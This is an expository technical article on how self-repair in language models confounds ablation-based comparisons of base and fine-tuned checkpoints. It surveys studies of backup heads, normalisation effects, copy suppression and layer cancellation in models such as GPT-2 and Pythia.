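# Self-repair as a confound when ablations are compared across model checkpoints

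## Why one ablation number cannot compare two checkpoints

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts, routinely ablate (switch off) a component and use the drop in the model's performance to measure how much the component mattered. Self-repair, also called compensation, is the tendency of a language model's later layers to make up for part of what an ablated component contributed. The drop in performance therefore understates the component's contribution. This is a problem in a single model, and a worse one when someone ablates the same component in two versions of a model, one before and one after further training, and interprets a difference in the drops as a difference in how the two versions work.

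People compare checkpoints to learn what fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, for example on instructions or arithmetic, and it might build new mechanisms or only adjust the old ones. The *base checkpoint* is the model before fine-tuning, and the *fine-tuned checkpoint* is the model after it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that track which object is in which box. The same 72 heads, working alone, recovered 97% of the accuracy of a version tuned on conversations and 88 to 89% of the accuracy of two versions tuned on arithmetic. A new search in the arithmetic versions found larger sets of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. Fine-tuning had mostly strengthened existing mechanisms, with some additions.

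Other studies have examined the same question for other behaviours. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied the heads that determine whether a model follows a false statement in its prompt or the fact in its memory, and concluded that instruction tuning reweights the same heads. By contrast, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning reorganised the heads broadly and made a new set important, while reinforcement learning stayed closer to the base model. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that give up a correct multiple-choice answer after the user suggests a wrong one, and found that the heads responsible for this sycophancy were already present in pretrained models. Safety researchers who want to remove this habit, or to use a tool built on a base checkpoint on the deployed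 model, need to know whether both models use the same mechanism.

### Components, logits and the margin

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector, the *residual stream*, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the description of this vector that most later work uses. The vector starts as an embedding of the token. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. A layer contains several *attention heads*, which run in parallel and move information between token positions, followed by an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. A *component* here means an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron,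 each of which adds its own output to the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Apart from the rescaling, the path from a component's output to the logits is linear, so each component adds its own amount to each logit.

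The standard worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model's score, called the *margin*, was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

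The margin is a better unit than probability for this kind of work. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whereas adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Two checkpoints rarely start with the same confidence, so comparing probabilities can show a difference that comes only from the starting point. But a smaller margin can mean either that the correct answer's logit fell or that the wrong answer's logit rose, so it is worth looking at the two logits separately as well.

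A *circuit* is the set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads for the Mary-and-John task. Three "name mover" heads near its end attend to the name that occurred only once and copy it to the output.

### Three ways to remove a component

*Ablation* replaces a component's output and then runs the rest of the model as usual. The replacement is a vector of zeros in *zero ablation*, the component's average output over a reference set of prompts in *mean ablation*, and the component's output on another prompt in *resample ablation*.

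Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suggested that later components may depend on the average output as a constant background. They instead replaced a component's output with its mean over sentences containing three unrelated names, which kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name had appeared twice. Resampling uses values the component really produces, but adds noise from the particular prompt drawn. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as uncalibrated points on one scale, from the component's normal signal to the signal it would carry on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. On that view, the same type of ablation can be a larger intervention in one checkpoint than in the other.

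A coding error can also make ablation results wrong. The heads of a layer share one output matrix, which mixes their results before they reach the residual stream. To remove a single head, the code has to zero that head's slice before the mixing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice after the mixing, which removed part of every head's output. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the per-head effects from the faulty code had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the correct code, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. It makes sense to rule out this error before interpreting any difference between checkpoints.

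### Direct effect, ablation effect and self-repair

Two natural measures of a component's importance are its direct effect and its ablation effect. The *direct effect* is what the component's own output adds to a logit or to the margin without passing through later components. One computes it from an ordinary run, without ablation, by taking the component's output vector, applying the final rescaling with the factor from that run, and measuring how far the result points in the direction of the correct token, or of the correct token minus its competitor. The *ablation effect*, called the total effect in causal inference, is the change in the logit or margin when one ablates the component and leaves everything after it free to respond.

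*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the ablation effect with the direct effect for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that call for a fact. The ablation effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, because later layers had changed their own outputs in ways that counteracted the ablation. Without such changes, one would expect the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the component's own addition and may also damage later components that relied on it.

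Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the discrepancy as

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in direct effect).

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablation brings this to about zero, so the direct effect changes by −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model restored 0.3 of the 0.5 lost, or 60%.

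Shares of this size are realistic. McGrath and colleagues ablated a whole layer's attention at a time and estimated the restored share at roughly 70% in the middle layers of their model. The effect is more extreme in the Mary-and-John circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers together, the margin dropped by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin changed by 0.28 from 2.57, about 11%. The name movers are the *primary components* here, the heads that normally perform the task. *Backup components* are the heads that contribute more once the primary ones are gone. A researcher who knew only the 5% or the 11% would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

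The definition has two limits. First, the restored share is an average, and Rushing and Nanda found that for a single head it varied widely from token to token. It sometimes exceeded 100%, meaning that the ablation improved the prediction. Second, the share means little for early components, which act mainly by providing input to later ones. They have almost no direct effect but often a large ablation effect, so the formula gives a negative number, which indicates damage downstream. The following example therefore uses a late head with a sizeable positive direct effect.

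### One smaller drop, three explanations

Suppose a researcher ablates head A in both checkpoints, and the margin falls by 1.5 in the base checkpoint and by 0.6 in the fine-tuned one. The smaller drop could mean that fine-tuning made the model rely less on head A, or that self-repair compensates for more of the ablation in the fine-tuned checkpoint.

Let *a* be the head's direct effect on the margin, and assume that the ablation removes all of it. Let *r* be the share that later parts of the model restore. Then

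cost of ablation = *a*(1 − *r*).

Say that in the base checkpoint the head adds 2.0 to the margin and later parts restore a quarter of that. The cost is 2.0 × 0.75 = 1.5, as observed. For the fine-tuned checkpoint at least three quite different stories give 0.6:

| Checkpoint and explanation | Direct effect *a* | Share restored *r* | Amount restored | Cost of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
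| Fine-tuned, compensation shift | 2.0 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned, mechanism change | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned, both | 3.0 | 0.80 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

In a *compensation shift*, head A does exactly what it did before, but later parts of the model respond more strongly to its removal. In a *mechanism change*, the head computes or writes something different in the unablated model. In this example, it writes less than half of what it used to, and the later parts respond as before. The bottom row combines the two changes and is the most troublesome case, because the head looks less important after fine-tuning even though it contributes more to the answer. Its ablation effect shrinks because the compensation has grown by more than the contribution.

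These three are picked from a continuum. Any direct effect *a* of 0.6 or more fits the fine-tuned result, with *r* = 1 − 0.6/*a*. Running more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the 0.6 but does not separate *a* from *r*. The base checkpoint's 2.0 and 0.25 are stipulated here, but in practice its single ablation number would leave the same two values unknown. A different kind of measurement would help, such as the head's direct effect in each checkpoint, or the same ablation with all later components held at their pre-ablation outputs.

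Pandere and colleagues suppressed the five heads that most favour the prompt over the model's memory. In the three base models, the share of cases in which the model followed the prompt fell by 0.83, 0.41 and 0.31. The drops were smaller in the instruction-tuned models. They read this as a floor effect, because the tuned models followed the prompt in only 22 to 37% of cases before suppression and the rate had little room to fall. That reading is sensible, but stronger compensation in the tuned models would also shrink the drop, and the rate alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Their main conclusion, that the same heads still control the choice after tuning, depends much more on the overlap between the lists of important heads than on the size of these drops.

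Equal ablation effects can also hide a difference between checkpoints. If the effect were 1.5 in both, the fine-tuned checkpoint could still have *a* = 6.0 and *r* = 0.75, meaning that its head writes three times as much as in the other checkpoint and its later layers restore three times the share. Finding no difference in effect is therefore weak evidence that a circuit has survived fine-tuning. Different groups of heads inside one model can also have similar effects. In a pilot experiment for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge during training for reasoning, mean ablation of five "reasoning" heads lowered a mathematics score from about 60 to about 50, and mean ablation of five heads from the base model's circuit did the same.

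*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows how widely ablation results can vary between models. In each of several models, it ablated five induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. This removed 3.6% of the measured gain in GPT-2-large and 63.7% in the most affected model. The paper attributes the small losses in the larger models to compensation, but part of the gap may arise because five heads are a small fraction of GPT-2-large's 720. Two checkpoints of one model have the same number of heads, so that difference doesn't affect their comparison, but the problem shown in the table remains.

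Measuring the repair itself can still mislead if one compares raw amounts. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) identifies repair as the gap between the output after an ablation and the output if nothing downstream responded, and warns that its experiments do not match the removed contribution across models. In the table, the amount restored falls from 0.5 to 0.2 under the mechanism change, which looks like weaker compensation, but the later layers still restore exactly a quarter of what the ablation removes.

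## What happens downstream when a head or layer is removed

Researchers first saw self-repair in detail in 2022, in the Mary-and-John task, formally called *indirect object identification*. John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. A model can get the right answer by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, does roughly this. Its earlier heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry that information to the last position in the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John" and towards "Mary".

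### Name movers and their backups

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). On average they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the model's early representation of a name through each head's weights and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The same name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases for each name mover, against less than 20% for an average head.

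Two other late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have the opposite effect. These *negative name movers* also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, which reduces the margin. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. A head can therefore contribute to self-repair by reducing the margin less, as well as by adding more to it.

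Wang and colleagues found the *backup name movers* by accident. They had ablated the name movers together only to check that they had not missed any others. When the margin barely fell, they measured direct effects again in the ablated model and picked the eight heads with the largest ones. Before the ablation, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two favour the repeated name. The researchers chose to stop at eight, so other heads may also compensate.

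In 2026, Gong and colleagues measured how the direct effects change when the name movers are removed. They used zero ablation and 96 prompts from one template, whereas Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 templates, so the margins in the two studies differ.

| Part of GPT-2 small | Before ablation | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
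| Direct effect of the 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Direct effect of the other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The ablation removed 2.52 from the margin, but only 0.28 of that reached the output, so the rest of the model restored 2.24, or 89%. The eight known backups supplied about half of the restored amount. The other half came from heads not on the list of backups, including the negative name movers. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct effect rose after the ablation, the negative name mover 10.7 was repeatedly among the top eight. Someone who compared only the eight known backups in two checkpoints would therefore miss about half of the compensation.

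The split is similar in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* ablated the ten heads that contribute most to retrieving the name, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 logits came from heads that normally suppress the answer but suppressed it less after the ablation, 0.51 from other heads and MLP layers, and the remainder from the final normalisation.

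### Backups contribute before any ablation

Gong and colleagues' figures show that the eight backup heads are already partly active before any ablation, although they call these heads dormant. The backups add 0.57 to the margin in the unablated model, which is more than a fifth of it. They also place 0.19 of their attention on the correct name, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6 is typical, with a direct effect of 0.07 before the ablation and 0.21 after it. Rushing and Nanda had already noticed in 2024 that the backups sometimes move names on ordinary text without any ablation.

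The increase is also gradual. Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured how much more margin the model lost at each step when they also ablated a backup. The average loss rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104, in almost equal steps, while the loss for random heads did not rise. There is no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on. Ahmad and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different intervention. Of the ten heads in this circuit that their method could reach, seven changed their contribution roughly in proportion to how much of the upstream signal was gone, all in the direction that offsets the loss.

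If backups respond in proportion, they should also respond when a change in the weights weakens the primary heads. In an experiment that supports this, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* rounded the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, using a deliberately crude method, and left the heads running. Their direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. Fine-tuning that weakened a name mover might likewise leave the margin nearly unchanged, because the backups would already be contributing more before any ablation.

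Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups sustain the behaviour, which a larger direct effect alone does not prove. They ablated the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the ordinary run, so that the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the standard deviation between draws was 0.37, so the comparison is loose. The 0.57 is also only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct effect had grown. A likely reason is that the remaining components could still respond and made up for part of what the backups no longer supplied.

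### Removing a whole layer: the hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues showed that compensation is not limited to one task or to GPT-2. They used a model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They tracked the logit of the token that the model ranked highest in the ordinary run, rather than a margin.

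Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer.
2. Run it again with the output of one layer replaced by the layer's output on a different prompt. They did this with 15 alternative prompts, because the result varied a lot from one replacement to the next.
3. Record the direct effects of all later layers again and subtract the values from the first run. The differences show which layers compensated, and by how much.

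McGrath and colleagues present examples in which ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute much more, which they named the *hydra effect*. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 took over part of its role, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it by less once the ablated layer no longer raised it.

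They repeated the measurement for every layer and prompt, and fitted a line relating each layer's direct effect to the total change in the layers after it. A slope of 1 would mean that later layers restore everything an ablation removes, and a slope of 0 that they restore nothing. In the 32-layer model, the slope was below 1 at every layer after layer 13, so compensation was incomplete on average and the logit fell. The roughly 70% restored in the middle layers is also an average of this kind.

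In the same analysis, the fitted line at layer 23 explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. The response was therefore very predictable from the direct effect at that layer, but the 92% is not the share of the loss that later layers restored.

Whether attention or MLP layers compensate more depends on the depth of the ablation. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, changes in later attention layers contributed more. By layer 22, the MLP layers' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that subtracted less. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, changes in the attention heads are enough to account for everything restored after the name-mover ablation. Measuring only attention heads could therefore miss nearly all of the compensation in one model, even if it is sufficient in another.

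The experiment also weakened an early explanation of self-repair. Wang and colleagues had guessed that it comes from dropout, a technique that sets random activations to zero during training and so trains a model to cope with missing parts. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout cannot be necessary, though it may strengthen the effect in models that use it. It is odd that a model is robust to damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would reward the model for having a replacement, but they did not test this.

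### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also occurs when a single head is removed and the model runs on ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens from The Pile, the Pythia models' training text, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, the logit of the correct next token fell by less, on average, than the head's direct effect on it.

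A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects tokens where it has little. Rushing and Nanda also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B did, although no later head or MLP can compensate for them, because the final normalisation also restores part of the lost effect.

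The repair was usually partial, though it sometimes overshot. It varied so much between tokens that Rushing and Nanda reject any rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%". They plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Head 20.14 had large direct effects on some tokens, but these effects were not clearly related to the change in the logit after ablation, which suggests that later components restored nearly all of the head's contribution.

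This scatter affects how to calculate the restored share. Dividing the restored amount by the direct effect for each token gives absurd values when the direct effect is close to zero, and Rushing and Nanda found such fractions extreme and uninformative. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* avoids the problem by averaging both quantities over all prompts before dividing. Choosing tokens for a checkpoint comparison requires the same care, since the 2% of tokens on which a head matters most may change after fine-tuning.

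Rushing and Nanda consider partial repair a fairly minor problem for finding circuits. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when repair halves their measured ablation effects, and only borderline heads risk being misclassified. This argument is reasonable when the aim is a list of important heads. It is of little help to someone who wants to know whether a head's ablation effect fell from 1.5 to 0.6 because the head changed, since they are using the size of the effect as their evidence.

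### Are induction heads an exception?

Rushing and Nanda also mention, anecdotally and without measurements, that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired. They suggest that these tasks may be so basic that the model always relies on dedicated heads for them. Previous-token heads record at each position which token came before, which is information that induction heads need. Because previous-token heads work mainly through later heads, the restored share of their direct effect means little.

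Results from 2026 cast doubt on the exception for induction heads. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six architecture families on random token sequences that each appeared twice, so a model could predict the second appearance only by copying the first. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads and then the ten heads whose ablation effect had grown most after the first removal. The loss was 1.9 to 22 times as large as when the ten additional heads were chosen at random. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a similar result for one model. Ablating five induction heads removed 60.8% of the model's gain from repetition. Ablating the whole group they belong to removed virtually all of it, although the other heads in the group had almost no effect when ablated one at a time.

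These results establish that other heads can also copy, which is weaker than establishing that they compensate. Suppose two heads each add 1.0 to a logit and neither responds to the other. Removing one lowers the logit by 1.0, removing both lowers it by 2.0, and each ablation measures its head correctly. Ablation effects are misleading only if the second head adds more once the first is gone. In three of Gong and colleagues' eight models, picking the ten additional heads by their ordinary ablation effect, measured with the first four still in place, led to a larger loss than picking them by growth. In those models at least, part of the loss came from heads that already mattered before the first removal.

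In the same study, Gong and colleagues ran a closer test on GPT-2 small. After removing a set of heads, they held each remaining head in turn at its ordinary output and took the further drop in performance as the repair carried by that head. The rank correlation between the repair a head carried and the growth in its ablation effect was 0.19 for induction heads and 0.20 for name movers. Both values are low, but they give no reason to think that induction heads differ from name movers in this respect. Anyone who compares an induction head across checkpoints should measure the compensation for it rather than assume there is none.

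### The same task in models of different sizes

The share that a model restores can differ greatly even when the task and the training data are the same. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measured this share on the Mary-and-John task in six Pythia models, which were trained on the same text in the same order. The experiment removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect from each model, whereas some of the paper's other experiments did not match the amount removed. The shares in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

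| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in margin | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means that the margin rose. In the three smallest models, ablating heads that retrieve the correct name slightly increased the model's preference for it, although these heads add about 0.8 to the margin in the ordinary run. In the three largest models, at least half of the loss reached the output. The table shows that the restored share isn't a fixed property of the task, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning changes that share, because two checkpoints of one model don't differ in size.

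The larger models still have backups. In the paper, covering 90% of the positive response to the ablation takes one head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model. With those 34 heads held at their ordinary outputs, the ablation lowered the 12B model's margin by 0.88 instead of 0.58. Yet the summed change in direct effect over all the attention heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups was only 0.07. Some heads may add more after the ablation while others add less, so that the changes largely cancel, but the paper does not test this explanation. If it is right, a small amount of net compensation can hide large changes in individual heads, and fine-tuning could alter the total by affecting either the heads that add more or those that add less.

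## What produces the compensation

Backup heads are only one source of compensation. The normalisation after the last layer can restore part of a lost contribution even if every other component's output stays the same. Components that normally lower the correct answer's logit can lower it less, and an attention head can draw the same information from another position in the prompt. Fine-tuning could change any of these without changing the others.

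### Normalisation

Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream vector *r* by a scaling factor *S*, which is proportional to the length of *r*. LayerNorm and RMSNorm, the two usual methods, include other steps, but one can merge those into the neighbouring weight matrices. If *u* is the unembedding direction of the correct token, that token's logit is (*r* · *u*)/*S*.

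Suppose someone ablates a head in the last layer, so that no later component can respond. The stream changes by a vector *d*, the replacement output minus the original one, and the scaling factor changes to *S*′. The new logit is (*r* · *u*)/*S*′ + (*d* · *u*)/*S*′. The first part equals the old logit times *S*/*S*′. Direct effects use the original factor, so the change in direct effect is (*d* · *u*)/*S*, and the second part is *S*/*S*′ times that change. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

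change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

The repair comes from the first term. If the ablation shortens the residual stream, *S*′ is smaller than *S*, so dividing by *S*′ enlarges everything that is left, including the other components' contributions to the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda measure each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary, so a shift that raises all logits equally doesn't count as repair.

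Take a ratio *S*/*S*′ of 1.02 and a head whose direct effect of 0.5 disappears completely:

| Clean logit | Gain from rescaling | Rescaled loss of direct effect | Change in logit | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +0.30 | −0.51 | −0.21 | 58% |
| 30 | +0.60 | −0.51 | +0.09 | 118% |

With the larger logit, the ablation improves the prediction, although the head and the ratio are the same in both rows. At a fixed ratio, a fine-tuned checkpoint with larger logits would therefore show more repair than its base checkpoint, even if no component had changed its response.

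Measuring the margin instead of the logit reduces the problem, because the formula holds for both and margins are usually much smaller. For the average margin of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a ratio of 1.02 adds back only 0.07, though that amount still doubles if fine-tuning doubles the margin.

Ablation usually shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest this happens because components often write in similar directions, so removing one output shortens the sum, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. They tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream became shorter on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even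 though the head's direct effect was positive. Only the final normalisation comes after these heads, so it must have caused the increase.

For heads in earlier layers, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the repair to the final normalisation. This remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers and models. They clipped each token's value to between 0% and 100% to avoid extremes, and they present this rough figure more as a sign that the effect exists than as a precise estimate. The paper's introduction describes the 30% as a share of the repair, but it is a share of the direct effect. If later parts of a model restore 60% of a head's direct effect, and 30 percentage points of that come from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for half of the repair.

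### Components that subtract less

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers, behaves on ordinary text much as it does in the Mary-and-John task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it responds to "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. When the residual stream contains this prediction, the head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

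The head's weights support this description. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts its logit among the ten that the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except attending to strongly predicted tokens and lowering their logits. The remaining behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over web text.

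This mechanism produces the compensation. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary" in the stream, so the negative heads attend less to that name and lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the margin rose after the ablation. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total increase.

Unlike the negative heads, backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, and they raise the logit of whatever they attend to. After the ablation, they attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit more, which also increases the margin. McDougall and colleagues could partly explain the negative heads' response by the residual stream direction that represents the predicted token. Removing that direction from the signal made little difference to most backup heads, so they must respond to some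 other part of the name movers' output, which the study did not identify.

MLP neurons can produce the same effect. Rushing and Nanda call it *erasure* when a later component cancels part of what an earlier one wrote, and *anti-erasure* when an ablation removes this cancellation. In their example, an early component adds *x* to a logit, and a later component adds −0.7*x* in response. The early component's direct effect is *x*, but the two together contribute only 0.3*x*. If ablating the early component also removes the later one's response, the logit falls by 0.3*x*, and the formula for self-repair gives 0.7*x*.

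This kind of compensation can change between checkpoints while the ablated component stays the same. Suppose *x* is 2.0 in both checkpoints, but fine-tuning strengthens the later component's response from −0.7*x* to −0.9*x*. The ablation effect falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The logit in the ordinary run also falls by 0.4, unless something else offsets the drop, so comparing ordinary runs could reveal the change without any ablation.

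Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often produce much of the self-repair. When they ablated head 30.8 of Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that restored the most effect typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, even though the MLP layer as a whole usually raised it.

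The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. For the head Rushing and Nanda studied in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. They also estimate that roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out. Following a short list of neurons from the base checkpoint to the fine-tuned one would therefore miss much of the response. A different list in the fine-tuned checkpoint could also come from using different prompts.

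### Attention that moves to another position

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. A head computes a score for each position in the prompt, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Lowering one position's score therefore raises the weights of all the others. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can hide a score's importance when several positions carry similar information.

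In their example, a head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the positions hold the values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Ablating the first score moves its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output remains 1. Only ablating both scores moves the weight to the third position and changes the output to 0.

Some components work by steering a later head's attention, as the heads in layers 7 and 8 do in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit. If such a component raises the attention score of one position and another position holds the same information, ablating the component may do no visible damage. The formula for self-repair can't detect this compensation because the logit doesn't change and the component's direct effect was already close to zero, so the calculated repair is also close to zero.

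Gradient methods, which estimate the effect of an ablation from the slope of the model's output, have the same weakness. The slope of a head's output with respect to a position's score is that position's weight times the difference between its value and the head's current output. In the example, this is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 for the first position, even though that position supplies half of the output. Edin and colleagues prove that the slope is close to zero whenever all the heavily weighted positions contribute similarly.

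Redistribution also appeared in instruction-tuned models, including a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on a fact-checking task. In cases where several positions contributed substantially, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of ablating each separately. These effects were estimated with gradients, instead of by running the rest of the model, to exclude compensation by later components. The experiment therefore shows that redistribution occurs, but not how much of a typical lost margin it restores. The amount must also depend on the prompt, since redistribution only helps if the prompt provides the same information in more than one place.

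### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

In many models, each layer cancels part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4, while layers further apart mostly added perpendicular or similar vectors. Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so −0.2 is a strong effect.

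The pattern appears in five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. MLPs seem to do most of the cancelling. Pretraining produces the pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was not consistently present 5% of the way through training, but it had appeared by 21% and grew stronger after that.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the later layer responds to the earlier one by scaling the earlier layer's output between zero and twice its normal size. The later layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. When they removed the earlier output entirely, the similarity became positive in some layers, meaning the later layer now added some of what was missing. They caution that such extreme settings put the model in states it never reaches in use, and that other forms of self-repair may contribute.

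How much of a component's output survives the next layer depends on the direction in which the component writes. Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer's response to small changes in its input and examined the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. A response of −1 means that the later layer completely cancels a small addition and, by the same approximation, completely replaces a small loss. A response of 0.5 amplifies a change, so a loss in that direction grows.

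GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this cancelling between adjacent layers. Self-repair is strong in GPT-2 small, so the cancelling can't be necessary for it. But the best-studied example of self-repair may therefore lack a source of compensation that most newer models have. Patrawala and colleagues measured vectors in the residual stream, so their results don't translate directly into a share of the margin.

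### The iterative inference hypothesis

These mechanisms explain how compensation happens but not why a model would have several heads able to do the same job. Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative answer, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, many layers successively correct a running guess about the next token. If a task such as copying a name still needs doing, the first head that can detect this does it and leaves a signal that the task is complete. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the task instead.

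Some experiments fit this explanation. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to copy names. They also added a head's own output back into its input. For some heads, such as 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, the head's direct effect shrank as they added more, as if the output signalled that the task was already done.

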